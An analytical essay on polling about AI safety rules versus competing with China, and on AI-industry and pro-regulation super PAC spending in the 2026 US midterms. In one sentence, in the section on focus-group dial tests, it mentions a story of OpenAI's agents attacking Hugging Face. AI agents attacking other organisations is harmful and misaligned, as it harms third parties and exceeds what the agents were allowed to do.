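In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they would support stricter AI rules even if that might hand the lead to China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority would. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it, even on those terms. Swartz gives no percentages, so the size of the majority is unclear. The firm, which works mostly for Democrats and progressive groups, named no outside sponsor. In its March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, most people supported stricter rules at home, keeping the American lead and slowing China down.

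Other polls have found similar results, but most of their sponsors wanted that result. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for slower development, surveyed 1,040 Americans. TIME reported that 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose. The result was less lopsided when the institute asked how the United States should use its advantage in AI. Half wanted it to use safety restrictions and testing to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23 percent wanted it to outpace China.

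The Semafor article *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, March 2026) describes a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens.

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) used a loaded question to ask 6,594 people which of two priorities was more important for the government. Helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if this limits tech companies' profits, was chosen by 58 percent. Only 20 percent chose helping American companies outcompete the rest of the world, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Nobody can tell whether the others were rejecting the international competition, the profits or the job losses. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) accuses the survey of "leading questions and false choices".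 It is right about this question, although ITIF is a think tank with funding from technology companies.

An academic experiment avoids some of these problems. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans. They showed each person nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. A computer randomly varied three features of each proposal:

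- whether it aimed to protect people from AI's harms or to strengthen innovation
- whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules
- whether the rules would be national or international

Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices. People chose proposals aimed at safety roughly 56 percent of the time and other proposals 44 percent, a difference of 12 percentage points. This understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of pairs. When the aims differed, people must have picked safety about 60 percent of the time. Americans were among those with the strongest preference for safety, but they had no clear preference between national and international rules.

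The experiment is good evidence that Americans value safety above innovation when the wording doesn't obviously favor either. It did not test what they would give up to stay ahead of a rival, since none of the proposals mentioned China.

### Wanting both, and hearing only one side

Voters can consistently want the United States to lead in AI and want rules for it, just as they can want the country to build the world's best aircraft and want inspectors to ground unsafe ones. The two goals conflict only if rules would make the country lose its lead, and the industry and its critics disagree about whether they would. The polls do not separate people who choose rules for different reasons. Some may be willing to lose the lead, while others may doubt that rules would have that effect or think China is already ahead.

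A forced-choice poll question also differs from an advertisement. The pollster states both goals and asks for an immediate answer, which has no consequences for the respondent. An advertiser can describe the Chinese threat in frightening detail, leave out the rule it wants to defeat, and repeat this for months. A majority that prefers rules in a poll might therefore shrink after a good advertising campaign, or it might hold up because the advertiser's opponents can advertise too.

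Researchers can measure a message's effect by showing it to a random half of a sample and comparing the two halves. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran a similar experiment, published in 2019 and described in the chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They told all participants that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a short article urging America to invest heavily to stay ahead, with a quotation from a national security official. Others read that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking. A control group read no article.

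The article about staying ahead barely changed anybody's views, but the Musk version of the war warning led to a 27 percent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. Zhang and Dafoe also found that support for investing and support for cooperating with China were almost unrelated, so many people evidently saw no conflict between them.

This is weak evidence about the China argument today. The control group had also read about the arms race, so the extra article may have told readers little new. It was also about military spending, whereas the industry now uses the argument against safety rules. There seems to be no newer published experiment that randomly assigns Americans to see the China argument or not, which is surprising given how much companies and politicians rely on it.

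In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed almost 6,200 Americans quotations from public figures without naming the speakers. More respondents agreed than disagreed (35 to 21 percent) with David Sacks's call to "do everything we can to help our companies win" by removing red tape. But 44 percent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man, and 60 percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that its builders must cultivate moral discernment. The Sacks quotation didn't mention China, and a general moral appeal is easier to agree with than a call to cut red tape. Toscano and Stone work at the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposes preemption.

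They also told each respondent about one imaginary candidate with a randomly chosen party and position on AI. Candidates who wanted AI companies to be liable for harm to children gained support. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws, but Republicans in Michigan and Louisiana turned against such candidates.

The research firm Engagious tested messages on small groups of conservatives and liberals, who reacted as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if America regulated itself. Most of them wanted a binding international agreement, which is not the industry's conclusion. The groups also disbelieved most of the promises in a script praising AI, though Engagious was looking for the best case for regulation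 and so had less reason to perfect that script. In July, warnings of catastrophe from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did not move conservatives. In August, Engagious replaced these with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, and the conservatives found the danger much more plausible.

### Influencers and advertisements

Leading the Future, the main super PAC network opposing strict AI rules, started in August 2025. Its largest donors were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, was to run issue ads. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation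 agenda* (2025) describes the aim as federal regulation in place of state laws.

Build American AI took the China argument to people who don't follow politics. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises a WIRED investigation of the group's social media campaign. In the first phase, influencers praised American AI in posts about family routines or productivity. In the second, marketing agencies offered some influencers thousands of dollars per video to warn that China's progress endangered Americans' jobs, data and security. In the suggested scripts, they gave this warning while cooking or looking after children.

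Some of the early posts were labeled as advertising, but they did not always make clear who was paying. The National Smokers Alliance had likewise kept its corporate funders' names off its materials. Some influencers turned the offer down because they disliked the emphasis on China. Nobody has published evidence of whether the videos changed viewers' minds. The campaign shows that the industry expected people to receive the message better from a friendly influencer than from an AI investor.

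The super PACs mostly kept AI out of their election advertisements, which were more likely to mention immigration, health care or a candidate's loyalty to President Trump. They made the China argument in statements to the press instead. In May 2026, for example, Leading the Future said that the candidates it supported would pass a national framework that "wins the race against China" and protects children (full statement in Axios' *Scoop*, 2026).

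Avoiding the subject is normal for single-issue groups, which use whatever topic helps their candidates win, so this doesn't prove that voters dislike the China argument. But a group with this much money could easily have tested the argument, and would presumably have used it if it had moved votes.

### Alex Bores

The industry's biggest election fight was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. The super PAC Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, according to *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026). The super PAC's advertisements attacked him over the immigration enforcement work of Palantir, his former employer. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was among the super PAC's backers.

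A rival network, Public First, spent about $15 million supporting Bores. Public First wants stronger safeguards, but it is also partly an AI industry project. Anthropic has given its nonprofit arm $40 million on the condition that none of it goes to elections, and Amodei and some Anthropic researchers have donated to its super PACs. The two largest networks in AI politics thus represented rival AI companies as well as rival views of regulation.

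Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could tell other politicians that a politician who had written an AI law had lost, but the district still chose a candidate who favoured AI rules. The attacks may have helped Bores for a while. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Public First spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future, and its candidate lost. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure.

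### Safe seats and flattering records

After the New York primary, the AI networks spent much less on competitive races. Using federal records, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on the Bores race. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centers and feared for their jobs.

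A less embarrassing explanation is that the primary decides who goes to Congress in a district that always elects the same party, so a group that wants allies there has reason to spend early. That doesn't explain why Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent, although it may have been saving for later elections. In October even Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

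Safe seats also make a super PAC's record look better. In the summer, CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, while two had not yet faced voters. The one who lost was Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, a former congressman with a fraud conviction. Fortune (2026) reported that Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, spent more than $1 million supporting Jackson, and that a Public First group spent about as much against him. Public First had won every race it entered except the one in New York. Most of these victories are weak evidence of how voters received either group's message, because a super PAC that backs favourites will usually win.

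The AI groups had copied this strategy from the cryptocurrency industry, and news reports often combine the two industries' spending. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts the combined total at $250 million, of which about $170 million came from crypto. The main crypto network, Fairshake, claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and that about half its money went to losing candidates.

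AI groups accounted for a small share of spending on the 2026 midterms, and most of their money came from groups that want stricter rules. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, cites a tracker that counted $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. Stan cites another that counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Either total is less than 1 percent of the election's projected cost, which International Business Times reports in *The Midterms Are Set To Cost Nearly $12 Billion* (2026).

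### November and the Democratic wave

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Leading the Future lost every competitive race it chose. In the South Carolina Senate race, it backed the Republican Darline Graham, spending $4.8 million according to press accounts or $3.2 million according to the federal records Gage used. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) counts only this race as competitive. Gage also counts the House races in Montana and North Carolina, where the network's Republican candidates lost.

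Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". One of its winning candidates was Scott Wiener, who had written California's SB 1047. But most of the Republicans it supported lost, in an election in which Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Sorting the races that Gage names by party, and leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats, makes the pattern clear:

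| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Public First (stricter rules) | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |
| Leading the Future (lighter rules) | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |

A candidate's party correctly predicts 12 of these 13 results, making it a much better predictor than which AI network supported the candidate. The two networks faced each other directly in one Florida district, where Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, so the Democratic wave that hurt the industry's side elsewhere helped it there.

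Thirteen races are a small sample, and the networks did not choose their candidates at random. Still, the wave against Republicans explains these results better than the AI money does. It also explains most of the success of two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which set out to make AI money a liability for politicians. They claim 11 defeats out of 11 targets, but both targeted the same Ohio senator, so only ten people lost. Nine were Republicans. The wave doesn't explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

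Leading the Future said it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that "2028 will show who actually cares", but it did not claim to have won in November. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had quoted its spokesman as saying the money would build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By that standard, a friendly member in a safe seat is a success, and the network did get some of those. Brad Carson of Public First said, "We showed our might", which is hard to reconcile with the losses of four of the five Republicans it backed in the table.

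### Did AI decide any votes?

AI probably decided few votes for Congress but may still have affected the campaign. Hashim thinks it did not decide how people voted, except in some local races and ballot measures, but Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped shape key races. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure is probably too high, because people readily agree that a topic matters when a pollster names it. When Blue Rose compared 39 issues in January, AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen faster than any other over the preceding year.

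*A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis finding that Democrats in more than 130 races for federal office or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, evidently because they thought the subject would help them. The backlash against AI may therefore have added slightly to the wave, which makes it harder to treat the two as separate explanations.

The local measures give a clearer result because voters were deciding about data centers rather than a party. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41. But such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so they are a poor guide to opinion in the rest of the country. They also tested the China argument only indirectly, because a voter can want America to win the AI race and still want the data centers built somewhere else.

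A super PAC that can frighten politicians doesn't need to persuade voters about China. A legislator who expects $8 million in hostile ads may drop an AI bill regardless of the polls, and the ads need not mention AI. Bores's defeat made that threat more believable, but what happened in South Carolina weakened it. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less than they did before November.
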